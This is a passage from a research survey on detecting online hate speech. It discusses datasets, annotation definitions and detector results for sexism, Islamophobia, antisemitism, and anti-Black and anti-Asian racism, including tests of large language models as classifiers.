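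Identifying intention was harder. The top-ranked systems had a macro-F1 of 0.57 for tweets and 0.56 for both memes and videos. Detectors therefore often confuse a sexist post with a complaint about sexism, or recognise neither as relevant, so deleting posts automatically based on their output would be a bad idea.

In *MemeWeaver*, Italiani, Gimeno-Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a detector that considers how memes relate to one another instead of judging each alone. It outperformed earlier systems on both EXIST and MAMI, a 2022 benchmark of misogynous memes. In *Beyond Binary Classification*, De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of Spanish videos with both yes-or-no and detailed labels for sexism, because they think yes-or-no labels alone can miss subtle cases.

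### Keeping annotators' disagreement

Since 2023, EXIST has used Learning with Disagreement. If four of six annotators call a meme sexist, a majority vote produces a hard label, which records only that the meme is sexist. A soft label records the split as 0.67 for sexist and 0.33 for not sexist. Teams can submit hard labels, soft labels, or both.

The organisers score the two kinds of answer separately. For the hard evaluation of whether tweets and memes are sexist, a label needs at least four of the six votes. The organisers leave out posts with a three-three tie, which are the most disputed.

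The official score is the Information Contrast Measure (ICM), which compares a detector's labels with the annotators':

ICM(s, g) = 2 × IC(s) + 2 × IC(g) − 3 × IC(s ∪ g)

Here *s* is the detector's set of labels for a post, *g* is the annotators' set, and *s ∪ g* combines the two. IC stands for information content, which is higher for rarer labels. The formula gives IC(g), the best possible score, when the two sets are identical, and −IC(g) when the detector assigns no label. The organisers rescale the scores so that IC(g) becomes 1 and −IC(g) or anything lower becomes 0.

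In the soft version, each label carries the share of annotators who chose it. Unlike F1, both versions penalise a detector more for labelling a sexist post as not sexist than for confusing two kinds of sexism.

The best soft scores for identifying sexist posts at EXIST 2025 were 0.67 for tweets, 0.51 for memes and 0.56 for videos. EXIST attracted 122 teams in 2026, and scores on memes improved. Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, came fourth at identifying sexist memes with 0.54, which would have won the year before. They came first at assigning categories to memes with 0.35, up from a best of 0.25 in 2025. The two editions used nearly the same memes, so the higher scores reflect real progress, although 0.35 is still low.

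Fasulo and colleagues used a Google model to turn each meme's picture and text into a list of numbers, then trained a small network to predict how the annotators had split. In the hard evaluation, the same approach came only 14th at deciding whether memes were sexist and eighth at assigning categories. This was partly because the team hadn't tuned the probability threshold for a yes, and partly because predicting how annotators split is a different task from making a decision.

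The main argument for soft labels is that people reasonably disagree about sexism. Fasulo and colleagues point out that a majority vote erases that disagreement and may silence minority views. If two women recognise an insult that four men miss, the hard label is "not sexist". Soft labels could also help moderators. A platform might remove a post that all six annotators would call sexist, but have a person check one that would split them four to two.

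The argument against soft labels is that some disagreements come from mistakes rather than differences in perspective. Annotators misread posts, click carelessly or forget the guidelines, and a soft label counts those errors as opinions. Kirk and colleagues therefore told the EDOS annotators to apply detailed guidelines instead of their own beliefs, and had experts settle disputes. A platform also needs one rule for everybody and must eventually decide whether a post stays up.

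Soft labels also don't show who disagreed. A label of 0.33 could mean that four men outvoted two women, or the reverse. Some teams in 2025 dealt with this by giving their detectors information about the annotators, such as gender, age and ethnicity. Six annotators are also a small sample, so a different six might have split differently. For the videos, Plaza and colleagues had eight students work in pairs of one man and one woman. If only one pair judged each video, its soft label could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, which shows very little about the range of opinion.

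Researchers don't have to choose between a single final label and soft labels when they build a dataset, as long as they publish every annotator's label. Kirk and colleagues published these labels for EDOS along with the experts' decisions, so other researchers can still calculate soft labels. This seems the best arrangement, because a majority vote can be calculated from individual labels but not the reverse.

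For the 2026 edition, the organisers also recorded people's brain activity, heart rate and eye movements as they looked at memes and videos, hoping to capture reactions viewers weren't aware of. Fasulo and colleagues analysed the brain recordings made during meme viewing and found no significant difference between sexist and non-sexist memes. They found a difference between direct and judgemental memes, but it was negligible. They used only linear methods and didn't test heart rate or eye movements. Other researchers have reported gains from combining all three signals, so the recordings may still be useful.

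### Named women, jokes and polite stereotypes

Abuse of a particular woman is misogynistic only if it relates to her gender, but abusers rarely explain their reasons. Calling a female politician incompetent is ordinary criticism, while telling her to get back to the kitchen is sexist. Calling her hysterical is harder to classify, since people use the word mostly, but not only, about women.

Gajewska studied this problem in 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving a prominent Polish influencer. She labeled 377 as misogyny, 44 as stereotyping without open hostility and 446 as neutral. Even her example of stereotyping, a comment that a country woman can leave the barn but the barn will never leave her, is debatable because it seems to mock the influencer's class more than her gender.

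Two LLMs, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, labelled the comments, and an expert chose the label when they disagreed. To check the models, an expert also labelled 100 comments without seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 79 comments and Grok-4.3 on 73. Cohen's kappa was 0.60 for GPT-5.5 and 0.53 for Grok-4.3, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some of the models' errors came from confusing misogyny with stereotyping, since both models matched the final labels more closely when Gajewska merged the two categories. But the models had supplied most of those labels, so the check on 100 comments is better evidence. A second expert would strengthen that check by showing how often two people agree on the same comments. Gajewska also used the dataset to test whether detectors trained on general abuse could find misogyny.

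Gendered insults are difficult to label because people also use them casually or in jest. A man might tell a male friend to stop being such a b*tch, with no woman involved. This counts as sexist in EDOS, as a casual use of a gendered insult, and 910 of the dataset's 4,854 sexist comments (19%) are of this type. A dataset restricted to hostility towards women would presumably exclude most of them. A detector trained on EDOS may therefore flag banter that a detector trained on the narrower dataset would ignore, and both would be correct according to their training labels.

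Memes pose a similar problem because the people who make them can excuse the sexism as a joke. A picture and caption may also be sexist only in combination. Other posts make sense only to someone who has followed the news. *Beyond Text* describes a detector that searches the web for this background before classifying a post. The detector ranked first in the soft evaluation at EXIST 2025, but the ranking doesn't show how much the searches helped.

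Polite stereotypes may be the hardest kind of sexism to detect. They contain no insults for a detector to recognise, the crowdworkers in Samory and colleagues' study sometimes missed them, and both EDOS and the Polish dataset have few examples. Researchers would have to look for polite sexism deliberately, as Samory and colleagues did with questionnaires, because collecting more posts from hostile forums won't solve the problem. Questionnaire statements are tidier than what people write on TikTok, however.

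### Hate against gay and transgender people

Research on hate against gay, bisexual and transgender people is partly separate from research on misogyny. Datasets usually treat sexuality as its own category, while attacks on transgender people may come under gender, sexuality or neither. The EDOS definition covers only abuse of women, so a comment attacking gay men would be labeled "not sexist". The definition doesn't make clear how to label a comment that attacks a transgender woman by denying that she is a woman.

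As the review by Clausen and colleagues showed, much of the research consists of datasets and detectors. Less of it examines how this hate affects people. A systematic review from April 2026 found only 13 quantitative studies with human participants, all from 2019 to 2024. Studies that recruited only sexual and gender minorities often found that more than 85% of participants had encountered such hate online. Studies of the general population found lower rates overall, but higher rates among participants from these minorities.

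Most of the 13 studies were surveys at a single point in time, so they can link exposure to depression and anxiety but can't show that it caused them. One experiment on hate against transgender people excluded 16 transgender participants because the researchers thought it unethical to show them the material. EDOS, by contrast, hired only women to read sexist comments, though it monitored the annotators' welfare throughout.

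## Religion: anti-Muslim hate and antisemitism

Most research on religious hate online studies either anti-Muslim hate or antisemitism, and the two fields use separate definitions and datasets. Researchers in both have to distinguish hatred of people from criticism of a religion, a government or a movement.

Under the United Nations definition, only people can be targets of hate speech, but many posts are hard to classify. People who hate Muslims often write about "Islam", and people who hate Jews often write about "Zionists" (supporters of the movement for a Jewish state), but people who hate neither group often use these words too.

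### Weak and strong Islamophobia

Vidgen and Yasseri (2018), in *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*, thought a yes-or-no label was too crude for prejudice that ranges from sly remarks to calls for expulsion. They started from the political scientist Erik Bleich's definition of Islamophobia as "indiscriminate negative attitudes or emotions directed at Islam or Muslims". The word "indiscriminate" leaves room for criticism of a particular teaching or preacher, but the definition still covers hostility to Islam itself, unlike the United Nations definition.

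They sorted tweets into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No negativity towards Muslims | A neutral tweet about Ramadan |
| Weak | Subtle negativity about all Muslims, or open negativity about some of them | A remark about how "different" Muslims are |
| Strong | Open negativity about all Muslims | A demand that Britain ban Muslims |

Sharing a news story about a terrorist attack and stressing that the attacker was Muslim also counts as weak Islamophobia. This rule is hard to apply because an attacker's religion is sometimes part of the news, so annotators have to judge what the emphasis implies.

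Vidgen and Yasseri collected 140 million tweets, mostly from followers of British political parties, including two on the far right. Three experts on prejudice and British politics labelled 4,000 of them. The experts agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.84 overall, 0.91 for strong Islamophobia and 0.74 for weak. They labelled 410 tweets as strongly Islamophobic, 484 as weakly Islamophobic and 3,106 as not Islamophobic. To balance the classes, Vidgen and Yasseri kept only 447 of the non-Islamophobic tweets, so they trained their detector on 1,341 tweets.

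The detector relied mainly on word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words people use in similar contexts. Embeddings from the team's own 140 million relevant tweets gave an accuracy of 69%, compared with 63% for embeddings from two billion general tweets. A better algorithm and six extra features, such as the number of mosques a tweet mentioned, raised accuracy to 75%.

The researchers then ran the detector on 109,488 tweets that 45 far-right accounts posted in 2017. To check its results, the same three experts labelled 100 tweets from each class the detector had assigned.

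| Experts' label | Detector: none | Detector: weak | Detector: strong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 91 | 22 | 4 |
| Weak | 8 | 68 | 23 |
| Strong | 1 | 10 | 73 |

The detector classified 232 of the 300 tweets correctly, or 77%. Only five of its 68 mistakes confused strong Islamophobia with none, and the other 63 involved the category between them. Some of the tweets without Islamophobia attacked other groups, such as immigrants, and looked much like the anti-Muslim ones. As in EDOS, the labels were correct, but a detector trained on them would learn to ignore hate against other groups.

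The detector classed 36,963 of the far-right tweets as weakly Islamophobic and 14,895 as strongly Islamophobic. If the error rates from the check held for the whole collection, the true figures would be about 33,000 and 15,000, so weak Islamophobia would still be more than twice as common as strong. Counting only the strong tweets would miss most of the anti-Muslim content from these accounts, which is a good reason to measure weak Islamophobia but not necessarily to delete it.

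The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, made a similar distinction in *Online Othering* (2026), a study of Jordan. The study has a separate category of "edge cases" for posts that demean a religious group but do not meet the threshold for hate speech.

### Religious hate in Arabic

Islamophobia is only one kind of religious hate, and it is rare in some places. Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2018), in *Are they Our Brothers?*, studied Arabic tweets about six groups: Muslims in general, Sunnis, Shia, Christians, Jews and atheists. They searched for neutral names of the groups in November 2017 and had crowdworkers label 6,000 tweets, 42% of which were hateful.

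They defined religious hate speech as insulting, offensive or hurtful speech intended to incite hatred, discrimination or violence against people for their "religious beliefs or lack thereof", which includes atheists as targets. The intent requirement is hard to apply because a crowdworker reading a single tweet can only guess what its writer intended.

The same team gave a breakdown by group in a follow-up, *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019).

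| Group mentioned | Hateful share of tweets |
|---|---:|
| Jews | 59.8% |
| Atheists | 56.4% |
| Shia | 49.5% |
| Christians | 36.1% |
| Sunnis | 11.6% |
| Muslims | 2.4% |

A detector trained on English Islamophobia would target the rarest kind of hate in this table. It might also perform poorly on hate between Muslims. Vidgen and Yasseri's scale measures both how many Muslims a tweet attacks and how fiercely it attacks them. Under their definitions, a tweet demanding the expulsion of all Shia would count as weak Islamophobia, despite its ferocity, because it attacks only some Muslims.

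These percentages come from a single month, and sectarian hate changes quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) found that surges of anti-Shia and anti-Sunni hate on Arabic Twitter were fairly short-lived. But the hostility to Jews is probably not limited to November 2017. *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (2022) describes another Arabic dataset in which Jews were again the main religious target, with 39% of hateful tweets.

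### Two definitions of antisemitism

Researchers who label antisemitism usually start from the working definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. It describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". That sentence is too vague to use for labeling, so researchers rely mostly on the examples that follow it. Some are about old stereotypes, such as Jewish control of the media, and several are about Israel.

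Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling explain in *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content* (2019) that the definition's drafters worked closely with major Jewish organisations and wanted to help police and officials recognise present-day antisemitism. More than 30 governments and international organisations had endorsed it, according to *Antisemitic Messages?* by Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023). Supporters value a common standard that also covers people who say "Israel" when they mean Jews. Critics think the examples about Israel threaten free speech by treating political opinions as hatred.

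Scholars of the Holocaust, Jewish history and the Middle East published the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism in 2021 as an alternative. They wanted a clearer definition that would also protect debate about Israel and Palestine. The Declaration defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", or against Jewish institutions as Jewish. Its guidelines give examples of statements about Israel that are antisemitic and others that are not antisemitic in themselves.

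An annotator using the IHRA definition of antisemitism can't tell from the text alone whether a post calling Israel an apartheid state is antisemitic. The definition's examples of antisemitism include denying Jews the right to self-determination, such as by claiming that Israel's existence "is a racist endeavor", so the post qualifies if the user means that any Jewish state is racist. But the definition exempts criticism "similar to that leveled against any other country", which covers the post if the user means Israel's treatment of Palestinians in the West Bank.

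Under the Jerusalem Declaration, comparing Israel with apartheid is not antisemitic in itself, even if the comparison is unfair. Adding that Jewish money keeps the world quiet about it would be antisemitic under both the declaration and the IHRA definition, because that is a classic stereotype of Jews. The two definitions differ mainly over claims about the state of Israel that don't use such stereotypes.

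Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026), in *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, chose the IHRA definition because they thought the Declaration depended too much on context and the speaker's intent, which are often missing from the text of a post. This concern is fair for the Declaration's borderline cases, but the apartheid example shows that the IHRA definition has the same weakness. Wiedemann and Wehrend dealt with it by adding their own rule that sweeping comparisons between Israel and apartheid South Africa count as antisemitic. The rule makes labelling easier, but it stipulates an answer to the question on which the two camps disagree.

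Researchers can also avoid the dispute by leaving out contested cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) uses written reports of incidents on American campuses, such as assaults and vandalism, rather than social media posts. It includes only the types of incident that both definitions count as antisemitic and excludes reports labelled solely as anti-Israel, which leaves 4,410 reports. Few people would object to those labels, but testing a model on them does not show how well it classifies the posts on which people disagree most.

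### From a definition to labelled posts

Jikeli and colleagues (2019) turned the IHRA definition of antisemitism into rules for labelling tweets. The definition refers to classic stereotypes without listing them, so they compiled a list from historical research. They also told annotators to judge a message by what readers would take from it, regardless of what the sender intended. Their example is a bot that posts random lines of Shakespeare, including one that ranks a Jew below a Christian. The programmer almost certainly meant no harm, but the line could still spread prejudice.

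Even with detailed rules, two trained annotators disagreed about how many tweets were antisemitic. Of 172 tweets containing a word that began with "Jew", one annotator considered 31 antisemitic or probably antisemitic, and the other 21. For 247 tweets mentioning Israel, the totals were 31 and 23. Most disagreements came from missed context or lapses in concentration, and few from different readings of the definition.

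Jokes were a particular problem. One tweet said that the Pokémon character Pikachu seems to be saying "pick a Jew" and called this a plot to corrupt young Muslims. Both annotators labelled it antisemitic. The user may have been mocking conspiracy theories, but a Saudi fatwa had accused Pokémon of promoting Zionism, so some readers might have believed it.

The 2023 dataset by Jikeli and colleagues contains 6,941 English tweets from 2019 to 2021. Annotators who called a tweet antisemitic had to select the part of the IHRA definition that applied. They could also tick a box to record personal disagreement with the definition in that case, which helps keep their opinions out of the labels. Two annotators read each tweet in its original thread, with its images and links, and discussed their disagreements. The team then dropped the few tweets still in dispute.

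For *Subverting the Jewtocracy*, Chandra, Sanchawala and colleagues (2021) collected only posts with images, because a picture can make harmless words antisemitic. In one of their examples, the text says that even grandma can see what's going on, and only the image shows that the post is about Jews.

| Dataset | Posts | Antisemitic | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jikeli and colleagues, Twitter | 6,941 | 18% | 0.66, before discussion |
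| Chandra and colleagues, Twitter | 3,102 | 46% | 0.71, both datasets together |
| Chandra and colleagues, Gab | 3,509 | 53% | |

Jikeli and colleagues' choice of search terms strongly affected their dataset. Most tweets came from searches for "Jews", of which 11% were antisemitic, or "Israel", of which 13% were. The team also searched for two slurs. One combines "Zionist" with "Nazi", and 88% of the tweets containing it were antisemitic. The other is an old insult for Jews, and only 34% of the tweets containing it were antisemitic, partly because many users were objecting to the word. The two slur searches supplied 12% of the tweets but 45% of the antisemitic ones, so a detector could score quite well by learning to recognize a single slur.

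Chandra and colleagues' detector combined a post's text, any words in its image and the image itself. It identified antisemitic posts with an accuracy of about 91% on Gab and 71% on Twitter. The gap may exist because people write more openly on Gab, which has looser rules.

Chandra and colleagues also divided antisemitic posts into political, economic, religious and racial types. Only 268 of the 3,305 antisemitic posts, or 8%, were religious, for example calling Jews the killers of Christ. Most were either political, with claims about Jewish power, or racial, which included Holocaust denial. Few of the posts concerned Judaism as a faith, even though antisemitism may belong under "religion" in a list of target categories. Training a detector to recognize religious hate from attacks on mosques and the Quran would therefore do little to help it detect these posts.

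The Decoding Antisemitism project, based at the Technical University of Berlin, studied a less extreme setting, readers' comments on mainstream news articles in English, German and French. It used the IHRA definition and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 22,000 labelled examples. The model reached an F1 of 0.70 on the 2023 Twitter dataset. The project has not published the examples, so other teams can't check the labels or train on them.

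### Codes, punctuation and conspiracy references

Many antisemitic posts avoid slurs and the word "Jew" by using codes that sympathisers recognise but moderators may miss. The number "88" stands for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and "109" refers to a false claim that 109 countries have expelled their Jews. From about 2014, far-right users also put triple parentheses around a name to mark the person as Jewish.

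Other terms refer to conspiracy theories that Jews secretly run the world, such as "globalists", "the New World Order" and "Zionist occupied government". Even the ordinary word "control" can be a code, as Mustafa, Dupart and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse*. They contrast it with insults for Muslims on extremist platforms, which often combine a respelling of "Muslim" or "Islam" with the name of something disgusting. Those insults may not be in a dictionary, but they are easy to recognize. "Control" is usually harmless, so a filter that blocked it would be useless.

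Codes go out of date because their users have a reason to replace them once moderators learn them, and because the people they target may adopt them. In 2016, after journalists had explained the triple parentheses, many Jewish users put them around their own names in protest, so the sign no longer showed that a writer was antisemitic. News reports and complaints about a code also repeat it, which is why most tweets with the old slur in the 2023 dataset were harmless. Many codes also have innocent meanings. For example, 88 can be a birth year or a football shirt number.

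A dataset therefore captures the coded terms in use when its creators collected it. Keyword searches make this worse, because researchers can search only for terms they already know. Mustafa and colleagues describe one remedy, a BERT model that another team trained to find new coded terms, although someone still has to check its results.

Some detectors can't pick up certain codes because researchers often clean text before analysing it. Chandra and colleagues deleted every character that wasn't a letter or a digit, and Mustafa and colleagues removed special characters. Both steps would erase the triple parentheses around a name and leave only the name.

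### Tests of large language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested whether a good definition is enough for LLMs to detect antisemitism, since they already learn many antisemitic codes and stereotypes in training. The study ran eight open models on a later version of the Twitter dataset, which had grown to 11,315 tweets. The prompts included either no definition, the IHRA's core definition, or the core definition with its examples. Adding the examples to the core definition helped most models but made two worse.

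The models did better when the prompt led them through a series of steps. They had to look for sarcasm and quotations, decide whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or warning about it, and consider the writer's attitude to Jews. They also had to compare the tweet with the IHRA definition, but most models seemed to do slightly better without that step. Llama 3.1 70B had the best result, an F1 of 0.66 with a majority vote over 30 runs. On the original version of the dataset it scored 0.73, just above the fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

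Patel and colleagues then read 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. In 28% the problem was offensive language, tone or stereotypes, and in 25% it was a quotation or news report. The models also flagged a fan's tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández, because his nickname resembles a slur. Some errors arose partly because the annotators had seen threads and images, while the models were given only the text.

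Wiedemann and Wehrend tested newer models on 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram, a messaging app popular with the German far right. An antisemitism specialist labelled the posts using 26 categories. A second person gave half of them yes-or-no labels, which agreed with the specialist's at a kappa of 0.72. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reached an F1 of 0.83.

Much of the difference between that score and 0.66 probably comes from the data, since Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of Patel and colleagues' best model, scored 0.79 on the same German posts. Older models usually did better when Wiedemann and Wehrend also told them who had written a post, since a Jewish newspaper that quotes an antisemitic slogan is presumably reporting it. The newest models gained little or nothing from this information and seemed to recognise reporting from the text alone, which is a useful improvement.

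Identifying the type of antisemitism was much harder. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b had an F1 of 0.74 for conspiracy theories about Jewish power but only 0.07 for posts that blamed the conflict entirely on Israel. These scores are rough because many categories had fewer than 20 examples. The two annotators also agreed poorly on that last category, with a kappa of 0.23, so a model could hardly be expected to match their labels.

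Both studies used the IHRA definition of antisemitism, but they applied it differently. One tweet in the English dataset said that weapons made in Israel were being used for genocide and ethnic cleansing. All eight of Patel and colleagues' models classified it as antisemitic. The annotators had labelled it as not antisemitic, and Patel and colleagues agreed with them because the tweet used no antisemitic stereotype. But Wiedemann and Wehrend's codebook includes accusing Israel of genocide as a category of antisemitism, so the models' classification would probably have been counted as correct in their study.

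Tests on anti-Muslim posts are fewer and weaker. Mustafa and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to score posts containing respelled insults from 0 (no hate) to 1 (extreme hate towards Muslims). The average score was 0.88, and they concluded that the model understood the words. But they reported no scores for harmless posts, so a model that gave every post about Muslims a high score could have produced the same result.

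GPT-4 gave a score of 0.1 to a sentence about someone's "Mohammedan friends", using an old-fashioned word for Muslims, and 0.9 to one about "Mohammedan wretches", so its scores evidently depended on the context. In another post it ignored "Abdul", used as a sneering name for any Muslim, but still gave the post a score of 1 because of an insult with altered spelling.

They also had GPT-4 sort anti-Muslim posts by theme. It did best on insults to the Prophet Muhammad (F1 of 0.88), mainly because those posts repeat the same few words, and worst on hostility to Muslim immigrants (0.53). Insults to the Prophet or Islam count as Islamophobia in this dataset if they go beyond "civil critique". Under the United Nations definition, annotators would instead have to decide whether the insult was aimed at believers.

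The same researchers used Perspective API to score 350 anti-Muslim posts and 350 antisemitic ones. The anti-Muslim posts had an average toxicity of 0.67 and the antisemitic posts 0.40, which the researchers took as evidence that hate against Muslims is more toxic. But they had searched for anti-Muslim posts with crude insults and for antisemitic posts with coded terms, which could explain much of the gap. Perspective also measures rudeness, and conspiracy theories can be expressed politely. One post about why "our zionist occupied government" would arrest one of its own scored only 0.30. The comparison does show that a moderator who removed only posts scoring above 0.5 would miss a lot of antisemitism.

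### Posts since October 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas and other militants attacked Israel from Gaza and killed around 1,200 people. The Israeli offensive that followed killed tens of thousands of Palestinians. Such violence often sets off hate online. After the 2016 attacks in Brussels, for example, the hashtag #StopIslam trended on Twitter, according to *Shifting Patterns of Extremist Discourse on Facebook* (2026).

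The test on 803 posts was preparation for a larger study, in which Wiedemann and Wehrend used gpt-oss to label 125,718 German posts about Jews or Israel from the three months before and after the October 7 attack. The model classed 1.8% of the Facebook posts and 15.9% of the Telegram posts as antisemitic. The number of antisemitic posts rose on both platforms after the attack.

Part of that increase came from a rise in all posts about Jews or Israel, which grew almost fourfold on Facebook and more than ninefold on Telegram. The mix of posts also changed. On Telegram, conspiracy theories about Jewish power remained the largest category, but accusations against Israel grew as a share. On Facebook, accusations of genocide went from almost nothing to the largest category, and claims that Jews or Israelis are evil or immoral also made up a larger share.

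How much antisemitism grew on Facebook therefore depends on the definition. Wiedemann and Wehrend acknowledge that more and more observers believe Israel's actions in Gaza meet the criteria for genocide, but argue that those actions probably did not yet meet them by early January 2024. Under the Jerusalem Declaration, many of those posts would presumably count as political speech, even if mistaken or unfair. The Telegram result is more secure because the conspiracy theories found there would be antisemitic under either definition.

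False alarms are a further concern on Facebook. In the test, the specialist judged that about a quarter of the posts gpt-oss flagged were not antisemitic. The test set was built to include a large share of antisemitic posts. Such posts are rare on Facebook, so false alarms could make up a larger share of flagged posts there.

Smaller studies add detail missing from counts. The Decoding Antisemitism researchers read comments closely and found people openly celebrating the killing of Israeli civilians, which they considered a turning point. ISD reported in 2024 that anti-Muslim posts had risen alongside antisemitic ones. A search limited to words about Jews and Israel, like Wiedemann and Wehrend's, could not have detected the rise in anti-Muslim posts.

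Few researchers have followed both kinds of hate with one method. *Leader-driven or Leaderless* (2025) came close. It searched Facebook for hateful phrases and political slogans in the two months after the attack and found 30 active groups. Three graduate students then read the posts, and one of the researchers labelled each group as antisemitic, Islamophobic, both or hateful in some other way. Groups that attacked both Jews and Muslims posted too little to track month by month.

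The labels in that study weren't equivalent, however. The team counted hatred of people associated with Israel as antisemitic, whether or not they were Jewish, because of the groups' connection with the conflict. They don't describe extending "Islamophobic" in the same way to hatred of people associated with Palestine, some of whom are Christian. A comparison of the two kinds of group would therefore partly reflect how the researchers defined the labels.

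## Race: anti-Black and anti-Asian hate

Race is the most common target in English datasets, but the targeted groups vary by dataset. Early work dealt with racism against Black people, although the "racism" label in one of the best-known datasets mostly covers tweets about Islam. No dataset focused on hate against East Asians until the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Tweets against Black people

Kwok and Wang (2013), in *Locate the Hate*, built a detector that sorted tweets into racist and nonracist. They focused on racism against Black people, who made up a sizeable share of Twitter's users. To label data without reading as many tweets, they selected tweets by account. This gave them a balanced set of about 24,500 tweets, according to *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017). Selecting by account probably adds wrong labels, because people who post racist abuse may also post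 about other things.

The detector had an average accuracy of 76%. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set, but not nearly good enough for ordinary Twitter, where racist tweets are rare. If ten of every 1,000 tweets were racist and the detector misclassified 24% of both racist and harmless tweets, it would catch about eight of the ten but also flag about 238 harmless ones, for a precision of roughly 0.03.

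The problem arose partly because the detector judged a tweet by its separate words. Such programs tend to catch most hate speech but raise many false alarms, because they flag offensive words regardless of how the writer uses them. A tweet saying that Black people should leave the neighbourhood contains almost the same words as one complaining that a neighbour said so. Slurs are also unreliable evidence of hate, since people quote them, object to them and, in African American English, use one of them among friends.

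### A "racism" label mostly about Islam

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, labelled tweets for racism and sexism. They first searched by hand for common slurs and other terms about minorities, then settled on 17 search terms. Several related to sexism, including the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants received abuse. Others were a slur for Black people, "asian drive", "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and "arab terror". Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of the 136,052 tweets that the searches returned over two months.

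| Label | Tweets | Users who wrote them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Racist | 1,972 | 9 |
| Sexist | 3,383 | 613 |
| Neither | 11,559 | 614 |

A tweet counted as offensive if it met any of 11 criteria, such as containing a racial slur, stereotyping a minority, or criticising one without a well-founded argument. Most of the criteria mention minorities, so the list largely leaves out hate against white people. An outside annotator reviewed the labels and mostly agreed with them (kappa of 0.84), and 85% of the disagreements were about sexism.

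Nine people wrote all the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, an average of 219 each. Waseem and Hovy tested their detector by cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth and repeating until they had tested on every part. Tweets by the same nine people were presumably in both the training and test data. The detector could therefore do well by learning how those people write, which would not help it detect racist tweets by anyone else. The EXIST organisers later avoided this problem by taking only one tweet per author.

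The racist tweets were just as narrow in subject. Nine of their ten most frequent words were about religion or the jihadist group ISIS: "islam", "muslims", "muslim", "mohammed", "religion", "isis", "jews", "prophet" and "#islam". The other was "not". Waseem and Hovy acknowledged that many of the tweets concerned Judaism and Islam.

Their best detectors used strings of up to four characters instead of whole words, which raised the F1 from 0.65 to 0.74. Of the 20 strings they listed as the strongest indicators of racism, 19 are fragments of "Islam" or "Muslim", such as "slam", "isla" and "musl", and the other is the letter "e".

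A detector trained on this dataset therefore associates writing about Islam with racism. It would probably flag a friendly tweet about a mosque and miss one saying that Black doctors can't be trusted. Waseem and Hovy pointed out that people need most of the frequent words in the racist tweets just to discuss Islam. But their searches also returned some harmless tweets with the same words, such as one arguing that banning Muslims solves nothing, which should have reduced the false alarms somewhat.

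The researchers searched for religion, which makes it an operationalised target in Yu and colleagues' terms, but they labelled it as race in the finished dataset. Someone who downloaded the dataset to study racism against Black people would therefore get mostly other material. Calling hostility to Muslims racism is still defensible, because the people who express it often identify Muslims by skin colour or name.

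### Anti-Asian hate during COVID-19

The first known cases of COVID-19 were in Wuhan, China, and many people blamed the Chinese, or anyone who looked Chinese, for the pandemic. FBI figures show that hate crimes against Asian Americans rose 77% from 2019 to 2020. Studies of how to detect anti-Asian hate also multiplied, as *Speech Detection Task Against Asian Hate* (2022) describes, and became a new strand of research within months.

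In May 2020, Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues published one of the first datasets on the subject in *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*. They used 14 hashtags to collect tweets about East Asia and COVID-19 posted between January 1 and March 17, 2020. From these, they chose 10,000 tweets at random and another 10,000 that contained at least one of 97 hashtags an annotator had judged negative towards East Asia.

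The researchers replaced hashtags with neutral markers before labelling began. Annotators could see, for instance, that a hashtag referred to East Asia and the virus, but not that it called the disease "Chinese flu". They could still follow a sentence with a hashtag in the middle, but had to judge prejudice from the surrounding words. The detector was trained on the same neutral versions, so it couldn't rely on hashtags that would soon go out of fashion. Other detectors would benefit from this precaution, because hostile hashtags are poor evidence that a tweet is hostile, and only 60.5% of the uses of #blamechina were in hostile tweets.

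Twenty-six trained annotators worked in pairs, and one of two experts settled each disagreement.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---:|
| Hostility | Abuse or intense negativity towards an East Asian person, group, state or organisation | 19.5% |
| Criticism | A negative judgement that stops short of abuse | 7.2% |
| Counter speech | Challenging or condemning such abuse | 0.6% |
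| Discussion of prejudice | Talking about the prejudice without joining in or opposing it | 5.1% |
| Neutral | Everything else | 67.6% |

Annotators found it hard to separate hostility from criticism. A statement that the Chinese Communist Party hid information about the virus counted as criticism, but a statement that it was just like the party to hide information counted as hostility. The annotators' kappa was 0.53 for hostility and only 0.27 for criticism. Vidgen and colleagues included the criticism category to protect free speech, which is a good reason to keep it, but it offers little protection when annotators recognise it so unreliably.

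The party example also shows that "hostility" here is broader than hate speech under the United Nations definition, which doesn't cover abuse of a ruling party. Researchers who label antisemitism have the same difficulty separating political hostility from hate speech in posts about Israel.

The best detector used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and had an F1 of 0.83 over four categories, one of which combined counter speech and discussion of prejudice. It also classified 83% of tweets correctly (1,660 of 2,000), so the F1 is probably an average weighted by category size, in which the easy neutral tweets count most.

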